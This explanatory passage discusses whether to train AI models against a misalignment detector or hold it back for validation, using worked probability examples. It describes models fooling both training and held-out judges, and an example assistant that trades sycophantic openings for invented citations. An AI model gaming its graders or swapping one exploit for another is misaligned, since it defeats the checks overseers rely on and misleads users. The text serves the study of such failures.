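MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, illustrates the case for holding a measure back. Suppose only 10% of training runs produce a well-behaved model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer uses the test only to accept or reject finished models, the chance that an accepted model is good is

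(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and a model can easily pass without behaving well, the chance probably stays near 10%. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a sentence is a good test, but it stops working if you advertise a million pounds for the translation, because people who don't speak French then have a reason to look it up.

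Rejecting models is expensive because only 18% would pass, so the developer would need five or six training runs on average to get one acceptable model. The method also depends on some runs producing good models. If only 1% of models were good and the test doubled a model's odds, about 2% of the accepted models would be good. Runs may also succeed or fail together, in which case repeating them achieves little.

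A more basic objection is that training on a measure may produce more good models, even if it makes the measure less informative. In MacDermott's example, training on the test would be better if it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, even if the test then became useless. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some measures are more valuable when used in training and others when kept out of it.

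A developer can also combine the two uses. Suppose training on one measure raises the share of good models to 40%, and the developer keeps a second test with MacDermott's error rates. If the training doesn't affect the second test, the chance that an accepted model is good is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%. That is better than either approach alone, but only if the second test doesn't share the first measure's faults.

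This condition is hard to meet. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, describes policies that learned to fool both the training judge and a judge kept for evaluation. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* reduces the risk by rescoring answers with two judges from different model families that aren't given the training criteria. Scores from both judges improved slightly. A reserve measure that relies on people or on checkable facts would differ even more from the training judge.

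A reserve measure also gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose models. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.1, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.19 better than it was. The developer should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before reporting the result.

In the invented example, the developer can safely give up one measure, the count of answers that open with praise. They retrain the reward model on the edited pairs so that it no longer rewards praise, then retrain the assistant. Suppose the share of answers that open with praise falls from 60% to 12%. The drop shows that the repair removed the habit, but it is no longer evidence that the answers are better.

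To test the repair, the developer uses experts whose judgements weren't used in it. If they prefer the repaired assistant's answers on 57% of 400 new questions, the result is 2.8 standard errors above an even split. The developer should also look for invented citations again, because the training didn't penalize them. If checking the answers flagged by the same detector now turns up 40 with invented citations in 1,000, up from 15, the assistant has probably replaced one exploit with another.
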